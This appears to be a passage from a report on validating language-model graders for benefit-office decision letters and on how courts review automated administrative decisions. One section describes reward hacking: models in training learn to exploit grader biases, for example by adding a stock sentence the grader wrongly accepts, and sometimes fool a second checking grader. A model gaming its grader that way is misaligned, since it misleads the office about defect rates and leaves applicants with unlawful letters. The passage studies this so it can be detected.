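The second step requires care because a ruling rarely covers the whole rubric. If a court annulled a refusal because nobody asked the applicant about her illness, the ruling may not address the quality of the reasons. A court that upholds a decision has often considered only the points the applicant raised, so "upheld" doesn't mean that the letter passes every criterion. If the court found a defect but let the decision stand because the defect was harmless, the label should still be "defective".

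Results for each criterion matter because a grader can be nearly perfect on appeal notices but poor on explanations, and an average would hide this. The office should also adjust the grader's instructions on one part of the set and test them on another. Otherwise, it will only measure how well the instructions fit the letters used to adjust them.

Litigated decisions are an unrepresentative sample of an office's letters. Most are refusals, and the people who challenge them tend to have a lot at stake or access to a lawyer. Offices correct many of their worst letters when someone objects, so those cases never reach a court. Other people may have given up because they couldn't understand their letter well enough to challenge it. The office should therefore add a random sample of ordinary letters, including awards, for the lawyers to label.

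The law may also have changed since a ruling. A letter from 2015 may have been lawful under the rule of that year but defective under today's, so the lawyers and the grader need the rule that the court applied. If a ruling is well known, it may be in the grader's training data, and the grader could reproduce the outcome without assessing the letter. Using recent rulings reduces this risk, as does changing the names and a decisive date in an old file and having lawyers label the new version. People wrote most of the letters that courts have reviewed so far, so the set also needs letters written by the office's own model, since those are what the grader will be used to check.

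### How far lawyers agree

Raw agreement is misleading when defects are rare. Suppose two lawyers each read 200 letters and each finds ten defective, but only five of the ten are the same letters. They agree on 95% of the letters, although each missed half of what the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

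Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both lawyers gave verdicts at random. Two lawyers who each fail 5% of letters would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Legal experts often disagree this much. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

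The reason for a disagreement matters more than its size. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 exam answers. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three main graders did. On the third question, some answers reached the right result without citing the provision that decided it, an exception for people who acted in good faith. The official marking rules didn't cover such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other gave them 1 or 2.

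None of the 26 models consistently marked as strictly as the third examiner, and 22 marked in or near the lenient range. A letter to Ms Berg that gives the correct result but never mentions the exception for good cause raises much the same issue, and a court might well side with the strict examiner. An office that picks the grader with the best average agreement will tend to pick one that shares the majority's view. Using several graders wouldn't help, because they would all be lenient. When the lawyers disagree, the office should look for a ruling that settles the point and rewrite the criterion instead of averaging the labels.

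### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose an office sends 10,000 letters a year and 5% are defective. The grader catches 90% of the defective letters and passes 95% of the sound ones.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective letters | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound letters | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The grader misses 50 defective letters and raises 925 alarms, of which 475, or 51%, are false. It judges 90% of defective letters and 95% of sound ones correctly, but there are 19 sound letters for every defective one, so even a small error rate on sound letters produces many false alarms. In a test set where half the letters are defective, 95% of the same grader's alarms would be correct. The office can use such a set to measure the two error rates, but to estimate the share of false alarms in practice, it has to apply those rates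 to the share of defective letters in its real mail.

These rates apply to a verdict on the whole letter. If the rubric has five gates, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound letter on each one, it will flag about 23% of sound letters (1 − 0.95⁵), or roughly 2,150 a year.

The assumed figures may also overstate the grader's accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, finds that they mostly err by accepting work they should reject. On science rubrics, one weak grader had a false acceptance rate of 19.8% and a false rejection rate of 4.4%. If a grader wrongly accepts the explanation in a benefits office's letter, the office misses a defect.

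Measuring the catch rate takes many defective letters. A random sample of 200 letters would contain about ten, and if the grader caught nine of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to almost 100%. If it caught 90 out of 100, the range would be 82% to 95%. Annulled decisions are valuable because they supply defects that would take years to collect by random sampling.

Once the office knows both rates, it can correct the grader's count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, with a margin of error that covers both the test letters and the letters people labelled. In the example, the grader flags 9.25% of letters, and the estimated share of defective ones is

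(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

which is the true 5%.

### Why misses stop being random after training

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and training a model against the grader changes them. Suppose the grader's 50 misses all occur because it accepts the sentence "We have taken your hospital stay into account" as an explanation. Before training, 10% of defective letters happen to contain that sentence. Training rewards the sentence, so more defective letters contain it and the grader's miss rate rises.

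If 5% of letters are still defective after training and 60% of those contain the sentence, the grader misses 300 defective letters instead of 50 and flags 675 letters instead of 925. An office that corrected this count with the old error rates would estimate that 2.1% of letters were defective and conclude that training had more than halved the defect rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for two models and recommends measuring how much the grader's accuracy differs between them.

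Models in training quickly learn to exploit such weaknesses. The review *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in graders, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. A second grader can help detect this. As Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in either grader can't make one score rise while the other falls, so when the scores diverge, the model is probably exploiting the first grader. But the review also reports a case where the trained model's outputs fooled the stronger grader that researchers used as a check. Lawyers therefore need to label a fresh sample of letters from the trained model, and the old test set can't replace that sample.

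### Evidence from legal tests

None of the studies here tested a grader on annulled administrative decisions. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026), a Chinese benchmark, is the closest in method. It took some of its cases from published judgments, but experts turned them into new questions with their own answers.

The study closest in subject is also the most discouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

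| Author of the judgment | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. The committee gave all three judgments fewer than 50 points and found fundamental errors in each, while GPT-4o's scores would have put all three far above the points threshold. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the Bielik text from the other two, although the committee found that text close to unintelligible. On language and style, GPT-4o's marks for the GPT-4.1 and Claude texts were within a point of the committee's. Members of the committee admitted that the judgments had at first looked convincing to them too.

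Three texts about one case can't establish an error rate, and GPT-4o is an old model. But the weakness didn't extend to formal facts, such as whether the person appealing had sent the authority a copy. When GPT-4o extracted these from 101 cases in another part of the study, its yes-or-no answers were 97.7% accurate on average. A benefits office can probably trust a grader much sooner on whether a letter states the deadline than on whether the letter applies the right provision.

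Nagl and colleagues obtained better results with a newer grader and a detailed rubric. The rubric gives points for each step German law students learn to follow: state a rule, define its elements, match the facts to each element and conclude. For each of 15 exam tasks, the researchers took one answer by a person working alone, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each of the 45 answers without knowing who wrote it. The main grader's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and agreement on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60. The grader's marks differed from that average by a mean of 10.8 points out of 100, while the three reviewers' marks for the same answer typically spanned 23.9 points.

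They then applied a stricter test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which checks whether a grader could replace one of the human reviewers. A grader passes if it matches or beats at least half of them. On human-written answers, the main grader and one of the five others passed, each matching or beating three of the five reviewers. With so few reviewers, that result is only suggestive. On model-written answers, with the task's author setting the standard, the main grader matched none of the reviewers. All six graders did worse on model-written answers, which is a problem for an office that uses a model to write all its letters.

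Having five lawyers label every letter is expensive. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the replacement test to sets where different people label different items. It compares agreement within all-human panels with agreement after a model replaces one person. About 100 items are often enough, but 100 random letters would contain only about five examples of a rare defect.

Graders do best when an expert has written down exactly what to look for. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for questions in finance and law. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three candidate graders marked whether answers met each criterion. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.589, and the graders' average agreement with the experts ranged from 0.535 to 0.605. The best graders agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. This is a modest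 standard, because the experts often disagreed with each other, even on criteria meant to be objective.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, did something similar for Chinese law, with 649 questions and 12,337 criteria. Three experts checked the grader on six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The grader's judgment matched an expert's on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. Its choice of the better of two models overall matched the experts' choice 90% of the time.

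| Study | Graders | Administrative law in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Karp and colleagues | GPT-4o | One case about a public contract |
| Nagl and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and four others | Public law is one of three areas, without separate results |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No separate results; finance and law combined |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 62 of 649 questions, so perhaps five of the 50 checked |
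| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 26 models, including GPT-5.4 Pro | None; partnership and company law |

Most of this evidence therefore concerns related skills, such as applying a statute to facts in an exam. Skill at one legal task also doesn't reliably predict skill at another. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's marks correlated with experts' marks at 0.81 for case analysis but only 0.47 for consultations, where the model being graded has to ask the client for missing facts. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.86, respectively.

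Newer graders may do better than all of these, and an office can check with little effort by running each new one on its existing labels. It shouldn't assume they will, since even the best of the eighteen evaluators that Zhao and colleagues tested did little better than chance at spotting correct answers that rested on incomplete grounds.

### What a good agreement score permits

Sorting drafts for attention requires the least of the grader. In the example, 49% of flagged letters are defective, compared with 5% of all letters, so reading the flagged ones closely is worthwhile even though about half are flagged wrongly. The danger is that officials stop reading the letters the grader has passed. The office can check for this by planting errors in some of those letters.

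A grader that makes many mistakes is also reasonable for comparing two versions of a model, because random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of letters. Chen and colleagues' grader was wrong about individual criteria far more often than about which model was better. But the mistakes cancel only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions, so lawyers should label a sample from each. Even then, small differences mean little. The top two of the 18 models in that benchmark were 0.09 percentage points apart, well within the margin of error.

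The grader's agreement with lawyers shows that it can label letters about as well as they do. That does not by itself justify releasing letters unread, because no person would have considered Ms Berg's case and adopted the reasons for refusing her. The serious argument for releasing them unread is that an official who catches only two-thirds of defects would miss 167 of the 500, while the grader misses 50. If those figures held up, the official would be the weaker check. However, Nagl and colleagues state that they have not validated their method for use in legal practice, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating a high score as proof that a model is safe without supervision in high-stakes decisions.

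The case for sending letters that nobody has read is stronger when the letters decide nothing and the recipient can easily correct a mistake, as with a request for a missing payslip. Even then, lawyers should regularly read a random sample of the letters the grader passes. If they read 200 and find no defects, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% are defective, which could still be 135 letters out of 9,075.

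## How courts review decisions and reasons produced with automated tools

Suppose the grader passes Ms Berg's refusal letter on every criterion in the office's rubric, and she challenges the refusal in court. The court will examine the letter and the file rather than apply the rubric. It may also ask what the software contributed and whether an official really decided her case. If the rubric misstates the law, she may be able to challenge the rubric too.

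Much of the software in the leading cases was simpler than a language model. It calculated nitrogen deposits, valued property or scored borrowers, and it usually gave a result without reasons. A language model can supply reasons for almost any result, so some of what courts have said about the older systems needs adapting.

### Automated and assisted decisions

In European data protection law, a person's rights regarding a decision depend partly on whether a human took part in making it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

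The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

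A benefits office could face the same argument if its officials sign nearly every refusal the model proposes, and the proposal might then count as an automated decision despite the signature. This is uncertain because the court was worried about a gap in protection between three parties, while an office that runs its own model makes the decision and can obtain the information needed to explain it. Officials may also agree with the model so often only because it proposes what careful officials would have decided. Planting errors in some proposals helps to show whether this is the case, because officials who catch most of the errors are doing more than signing.

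Dutch law uses the exception for authorised decisions. Jak (2018), in *Een black box voor een black box?*, considered what Article 22 means for Dutch authorities and noted that automated decisions in government were nothing new. *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a government consultation paper, explains that the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lifts the ban where an automated decision is necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but not where the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. A model that assesses whether Ms Berg's illness kept her from applying on time is arguably profiling her, while a program that counts the days between the deadline and her application is not.

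Her discharge letter is a further obstacle because it contains health data. Under Article 22, a solely automated decision can rest on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. Approvals are easier to automate in practice. The consultation paper reports that the Dutch driving test agency automates some decisions to issue certificates of medical fitness.

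British law has been more permissive since February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, described the change in a lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025). The general prohibition on significant automated decisions now covers only those that use special categories of data, such as medical records. Authorities can automate other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

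| | Solely automated | Assisted by software |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Forbidden unless an exception applies; the person can ask for human intervention, comment and contest | Article 22 does not apply |
| UK GDPR since February 2026 | Restricted for special categories of data; otherwise allowed if the authority informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest | Article 22C does not apply |
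| Administrative law | The ordinary duties apply | The ordinary duties apply |

The last row matters most for draft letters. If an official carefully checks the model's draft, Article 22 does not apply, but Ms Berg is still entitled to reasons and proper care.

Courts can also review a tool when it has not led to a decision. In 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people for possible fraud. According to the *Reflectiedocument*, the court considered that a flag significantly affected a person's private life even if it did not lead to a penalty.

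### What the authority must disclose

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its official summary of the ruling, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Sending the algorithm alone is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible.

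The company had claimed trade secret protection. The court held that a company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is hard to meet with a language model. If the office sends Ms Berg its rubric, she learns only what the office wanted the model to do. Rerunning her file with different dates comes closer to what the court requires. If the model refuses her in all 20 runs with the real dates, but proposes to excuse her in 19 of 20 when the hospital stay is extended to 12 March, the office can fairly tell her that the dates mattered.

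Dutch administrative courts reached a similar position but did not limit it to solely automated decisions. In 2017, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, considered AERIUS, a program that calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature. The court warned that opponents of a project could not check a decision based on such a "black box" and would be at a disadvantage in court. It required the authority to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked.

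A 2018 ruling about the Blankenburg road link near Rotterdam made the duty more workable. The authority must provide the case-specific data unprompted, but it can wait for a request before supplying standard data and calculation models. It doesn't have to attach every map and table if the decision makes clear which choices the authority made when entering the data.

The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same idea to property valuations for tax in August 2018. When a decision is wholly or partly the result of an automated process, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it transparent and verifiable if the person affected wants to check them. This wording seems to cover a letter that an official signed after reading a machine-written summary.

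For a benefits office, the division in the Blankenburg ruling might work like this:

| Information | Closest category | When Ms Berg should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The documents and dates the model used | Case-specific data | With the decision |
| Choices made in her file, such as counting from the date of receipt | Case-specific choices | With the decision |
| The model's version, instructions and rubric | Standard data and models | On request |
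| General test results | No clear equivalent | Probably on request, if she disputes the model's reliability |

It is less settled whether every letter must mention that the authority used software. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights argues that a letter must do so if the authority could not have reached the decision without the algorithm, because the stated reasons would otherwise be incomplete. The Council of State has advised that decisions should name the algorithms used, their purpose and the data. The *Reflectiedocument* reports that the Dutch social insurance bank uses algorithms to determine entitlements and describes these algorithms in public registers, but doesn't expressly mention them in its letters.

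Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 and ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag without giving reasons. The company must follow it. Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, said it had found errors affecting widows and large families, and asked for the code to look for more.

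The government's main objections were that it owned the copyright in BOSCO and that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses and reach applicants' personal data. The court replied that copyright mainly protects creators' rewards in a market, a purpose that carries less weight when the state writes a program for its own public tasks. The security risk described in the government's own expert report arises whenever anyone discloses source code. If that risk were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The court added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early enough to repair them.

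The ruling applies only partly to language models. BOSCO's code translates the legal conditions for the discount into instructions, and the court reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the parameters set in that code. Someone who reads the code can see whether a widow qualifies. A language model's code contains nothing about "good cause", and Ms Berg could learn no more from its billions of numerical settings. The closest equivalents to BOSCO's code are the written instructions and the rubric, which she could read and dispute. A supplier that owns them would also have a stronger claim to secrecy than the Spanish state had, so the office's contract with the supplier should include the right to disclose them.

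Disclosure duties still vary considerably between countries. In *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), specialists apply their own legal systems to an invented applicant, Ms Tramp, who asks to see an AI program after its negative opinion led an authority to refuse her a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. Under Austrian law, the reasons must let her understand the factors behind the refusal, but they need not include the source code. In Estonia, the code would probably already be public. In China, the authority could withhold an algorithm that was a state or trade secret, though the contributor on Chinese law argues that a general account of its logic should never count as such a secret. When an individual decision is based on algorithmic processing, French law requires the authority to disclose this in the decision and to explain the rules and main features of the processing on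 request.

A refusal to disclose can also lead a court to set a decision aside. In *Barre* (2022), Canada's Federal Court considered the case of two women who had lost their refugee status after officials matched their photographs to those of Kenyan citizens. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition software, but the border agency would not reveal its method. The court set the decision aside, partly because the refugee tribunal had let the agency keep its method secret without good grounds.

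### Whether the reasons are adequate

American courts have examined automated benefit cuts mainly as a matter of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give people adequate notice of its reasons before ending their payments. If a notice states a new amount without explaining it, the recipient does not know what to dispute.

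Idaho used a software tool to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not properly explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order against the reductions because the notices were inadequate. The following year, the trial court held that the tool itself violated due process because the state had built it on unreliable data. The state had discarded most of the records it started with because they were incomplete or contained errors.

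The two Idaho rulings concern different faults, inadequate letters and unreliable budget figures. Better letters would have fixed the first, and a language model could write them easily. But a clear letter explaining an unreliable figure would still have left people with the wrong budget, and might have made them less likely to challenge it.

Canadian courts focus on the decision and its record. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a decision must be justified by the reasons the decision-maker gave, and that a reviewing court can't invent better ones. *Haghshenas* (2023) applied this to a work permit refusal prepared with Chinook, software that helps immigration officers process applications. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had been used. The court said any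 other approach would "elevate process over substance".

That is sensible where the record is complete, because using software to help prepare good reasons doesn't make them bad. It offers less protection against poor preparation. If a summary omitted the second page of Ms Berg's discharge letter, the court could notice only if the record included the original and somebody compared the two. The mistake would be very hard to find if the office kept the summary but not the pages the model received.

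In the Indian case *KMG Wires* (2025), the Bombay High Court reviewed a tax assessment that had raised a company's income from about 31 million rupees to about 279 million. The assessing officer had cited three court decisions that nobody could find, a kind of error language models can make, and had overlooked a supplier's reply confirming the disputed purchases. The court annulled the assessment, sent the matter back, and warned officials making such decisions not to rely on a system's results without checking them.

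The overlooked reply was at least as serious as the invented citations, which drew most of the attention. Software can check whether a cited case exists, but somebody has to read the file to notice that the supplier replied. The problem is unlikely to remain unusual, since AI is already an "operational reality" in Indian tax administration, according to *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration* (Verma, 2026).

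### Reasons written afterwards, and reasons nobody held

When someone challenges a refusal, an office can use its model to produce a better explanation within seconds. Courts often reject reasons supplied only after a challenge. In the kiosk case, the authority at first says only that a licence "would be contrary to the public interest". All the contributors who discuss these reasons consider them inadequate, but they disagree about what the authority can do next.

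| Legal system | Can the authority supply reasons during the court case? | Likely result for Ms Tramp |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Probably not | The court annuls the refusal |
| China | No; the court treats them as inadmissible | The court can annul the refusal |
| Austria | It can add arguments, but that does not cure the original defect | The court decides on the licence itself and gives its own reasons |

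As *Case 2* explains for EU law, people need the reasons early enough to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. Language models are another reason for the rule, because an official can now produce new reasons without thinking about the case again, which writing them used to require. A generated explanation shows that somebody could defend the refusal, but most refusals can be defended, including wrong ones.

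The rule still allows an authority to reconsider. In a Dutch objection, the authority reviews the whole decision and can improve its reasons before any court is involved. For Ms Berg, that should mean an official rereads the discharge letter and is prepared to change the result. Sending the old file back to the model and telling it to write more convincingly would not count as reconsideration.

Under a related rule in American law, courts judge an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and they can reject reasons that are a pretence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected an explanation for a census question because it seemed to have been "contrived". Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (2026) that an agency risks the same finding if it simply approves an action that a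 language model has chosen and justified.

Ascher and Lewis's main example is a 2025 proposal by DOGE, a US government cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help abolish half of all federal regulations. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They also cite an appeals court warning that officials may breach their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries. A model's summary of Ms Berg's file could be similarly skewed if it left out the doctor's advice to rest.

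A court can't observe what an official was thinking, so it has to rely on records. A note the official wrote before the model drafted the letter is better evidence of that thinking than a signature. The note would also protect an applicant if the office tried to disown a favourable letter, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*.

### Reviewing the specification

Courts often review the instructions that authorities give their staff. A rubric can have much the same effect as an instruction, but its legal status is less clear. In 2019, Italy's Council of State considered an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts far from home. It held that an algorithmic rule has full legal and administrative force even when written in mathematical form, so judges must be able to know and review it. Spain's Supreme Court classified BOSCO as a computer program rather than an administrative act or regulation,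 but still ordered disclosure.

Dutch municipalities use valuation guides for buildings that rarely come on the market, such as sports facilities. The association of municipalities commissions the guides, which give figures such as a building's expected life. The appeal court in The Hague held that the guides are neither legislation nor policy rules, and called nearly all of them aids that municipalities and their contractors had written for officials. A municipality can use a guide but must still show that its valuation isn't too high. A supplier's rubric would have no greater authority, so citing its requirement of three nights in hospital would not be an adequate answer to Ms Berg.

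A rubric's wording can expose the office to several objections:

| Rubric | Objection |
|---|---|
| Counts only hospital stays of three nights, while the published guidance accepts any serious illness | The office follows an unpublished policy that contradicts its published one |
| Tells the model that the law allows no exceptions after 14 days, when it does | The policy misstates the law |
| Deducts points whenever a draft departs from the guidance | The office has closed its mind to unusual cases |

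The first objection succeeded in *Lumba* (2011). The British Home Office had published a policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but secretly told its staff to keep nearly all of them detained. The UK Supreme Court held this unlawful. In a passage that Sales cites, Lord Dyson said that the rule of law requires a "transparent statement" of how the government will use broad statutory powers.

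Nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed, until the state replaced that judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups. In *Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the public notice of the rule had not adequately described the change, which denied people a fair chance to comment on it. An office makes a similar change when it replaces its officials' judgment about what counts as "good cause" with a rubric, even if the statute stays the same.

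*R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021) gives a simple test in English law for a policy that misstates the law. The court compares what the law requires with what the policy directs people to do, and the policy is unlawful if it directs them to break the law. The Supreme Court said the test doesn't depend on statistics about how often people go wrong. A rubric with an unlawful 14-day limit would therefore fail even if officials corrected most of the resulting drafts. A rubric that leaves some questions unanswered is much safer, as long as it doesn't claim to state the law in full.

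In *British Oxygen* (1970), a case about industrial grants, the House of Lords held that an authority can apply a firm policy consistently as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Software can fail this test. Ascher and Lewis observe that a prompt can make a model incapable of questioning its premises, whereas even an opinionated official remains free to reconsider. Courts demand very strong proof that an official's mind is closed, but an office can test a model directly by adding a doctor's note to old files and checking whether its output changes, as it would when testing the right to be heard.

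In *Johnson* (2020), the court reviewed the design of an automated system, not only the wording of a policy. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, falls as monthly earnings rise. The system counted wages in the monthly period in which they were paid. If payday fell on a weekend and an employer paid early, two months' wages could fall in one period, sharply reducing the claimant's benefit for that period. The government defended the rule by arguing that a system with millions of claimants needed simple inputs.

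In *Johnson*, the Court of Appeal found it irrational to leave the problem unsolved. Sales takes the case as evidence that courts are unlikely to put an algorithm's efficiency above individual claimants' rights. A three-night rule for hospital stays would invite the same criticism, because it treats some people harshly only to make the model's task easier. *Johnson* doesn't forbid simple rules, though, because the court relied on how severe and predictable the hardship was.

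These cases concern policies that officials or programs applied when they made decisions. A rubric in a model's standing instructions works much like such a policy. If a supplier used the rubric only in training, no official may have read it, yet it still influences every draft. A court might then treat it as evidence of the office's actual practice instead of as a policy. In either case the office needs a copy of the rubric, which suppliers don't always provide.

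In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain in detail how the system handled the person's case. Freezing the model version helps meet the first requirement, but the second is much harder to meet with a language model.

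American agencies may also have to justify their choice of model. Courts have long required them to explain the assumptions and methods of any mathematical model they rely on. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency that uses a language model to write regulations must explain how it chose and developed the model, how it prompted it and checked its outputs, and why it considers the results reliable. They leave open how far this applies when the model plays a smaller part. Their argument concerns general regulations under federal law, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a state office that refuses one person a benefit.

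### What a rubric score proves in court

In the earlier example, the grader passed 9,075 letters, of which 50 were defective, so the office could tell the court that 99.4% of the letters its grader passes are sound. This is good evidence of a careful system, but it does little to show whether the letter to Ms Berg is lawful.

Part of the reason is that people with defective letters are presumably more likely to go to court. If 10% of them do, compared with 0.5% of people with sound letters, the court will see about 5 defective letters and 45 sound ones. Defective letters would then make up 10% of the letters the court sees, compared with about 0.6% of all those that passed.

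The more important reason is that the court has the letter and the file. If the office never considered her discharge letter, its success with 9,000 other people is no defence, because an average can't show that the office heard her or that the facts of her case support the result.

Courts apply the same approach to general criticisms of a system. *Case 2* describes two complaints about the automated processing of forestry notifications, which the administrative court in Tallinn ruled on in December 2022. The complainants argued that the system used a simplified procedure where a full one was necessary. The court accepted that problems could arise if the system failed to pass a difficult case to an official. The complainants would have won if this had happened to them, but the court found that it had not.

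A record of the individual case is therefore worth more than a score:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | The office tests its system | Whether this letter is lawful |
| The grader's verdict on this letter | The office checked the letter before sending it | Whether the grader was right |
| Log of documents opened | The official had the discharge letter on screen | Whether the official read it |
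| Note written before the draft | The official reached these reasons first | Whether the reasons are good in law |

Keeping such records also carries a risk for the office, because English authorities owe the court a duty of candour. Sales describes this as a duty to provide all relevant material that explains how they made the decision. If the grader failed the letter to Ms Berg and an official sent it anyway, that verdict will help her case. *Bridges* (2020) suggests that an office would still be unwise to test less so that it has less to disclose.

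In that case, police in South Wales had scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled against them partly because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police had also breached their duty to consider equality, because they had not established, through their own checks or independent ones, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Mr Bridges did not have to prove that it was biased. An office that had tested its model on matched files could answer a claim that it had failed to check for bias or had never inquired into the tool's reliability.

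The law professor Cary Coglianese would give testing more weight. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (2026), he argues that an agency can justify relying on an AI tool by showing that it performs better than people. He adds that deliberately refusing a tool with proven advantages would "almost certainly" be arbitrary. A tired official who wrongly refuses someone also does an injustice, and a court that examines only the cases brought before it will miss many such errors.

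Coglianese limits the argument to tasks where an agency can measure performance. When he consulted ChatGPT, it recommended lowering the US limit for ozone in the air from 70 to 60 parts per billion. An agency couldn't validate that answer by counting how often such answers are right, because it sets essentially one national standard per pollutant. It would still have to study the evidence and the alternatives. Benefit decisions are repetitive, so they are better suited to this kind of validation.

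American constitutional law offers some support for using test results as evidence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure people are due by weighing their interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. The Supreme Court said that the risk of error should reflect "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and test results are the kind of evidence needed to assess that.

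The earlier figures can illustrate such an argument. If officials also read every letter the grader passes and catch two-thirds of the defects, they find 33 of the 50 it missed, reading about 270 letters for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would harm the recipient, and it probably is if she might lose her home.

But *Mathews* concerns which procedure an authority must provide. It doesn't make a particular refusal lawful, and the recipient is still entitled to a notice with reasons. The value of validation also depends on what the office measured. A model could reach the right result more often than officials do and still give the wrong grounds. Zhao and colleagues found wrong grounds in 40% of correct answers. Most legal systems in this comparison would treat a decision as defective if its reasons were inadequate, even if the result was correct and a court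 sometimes let it stand.

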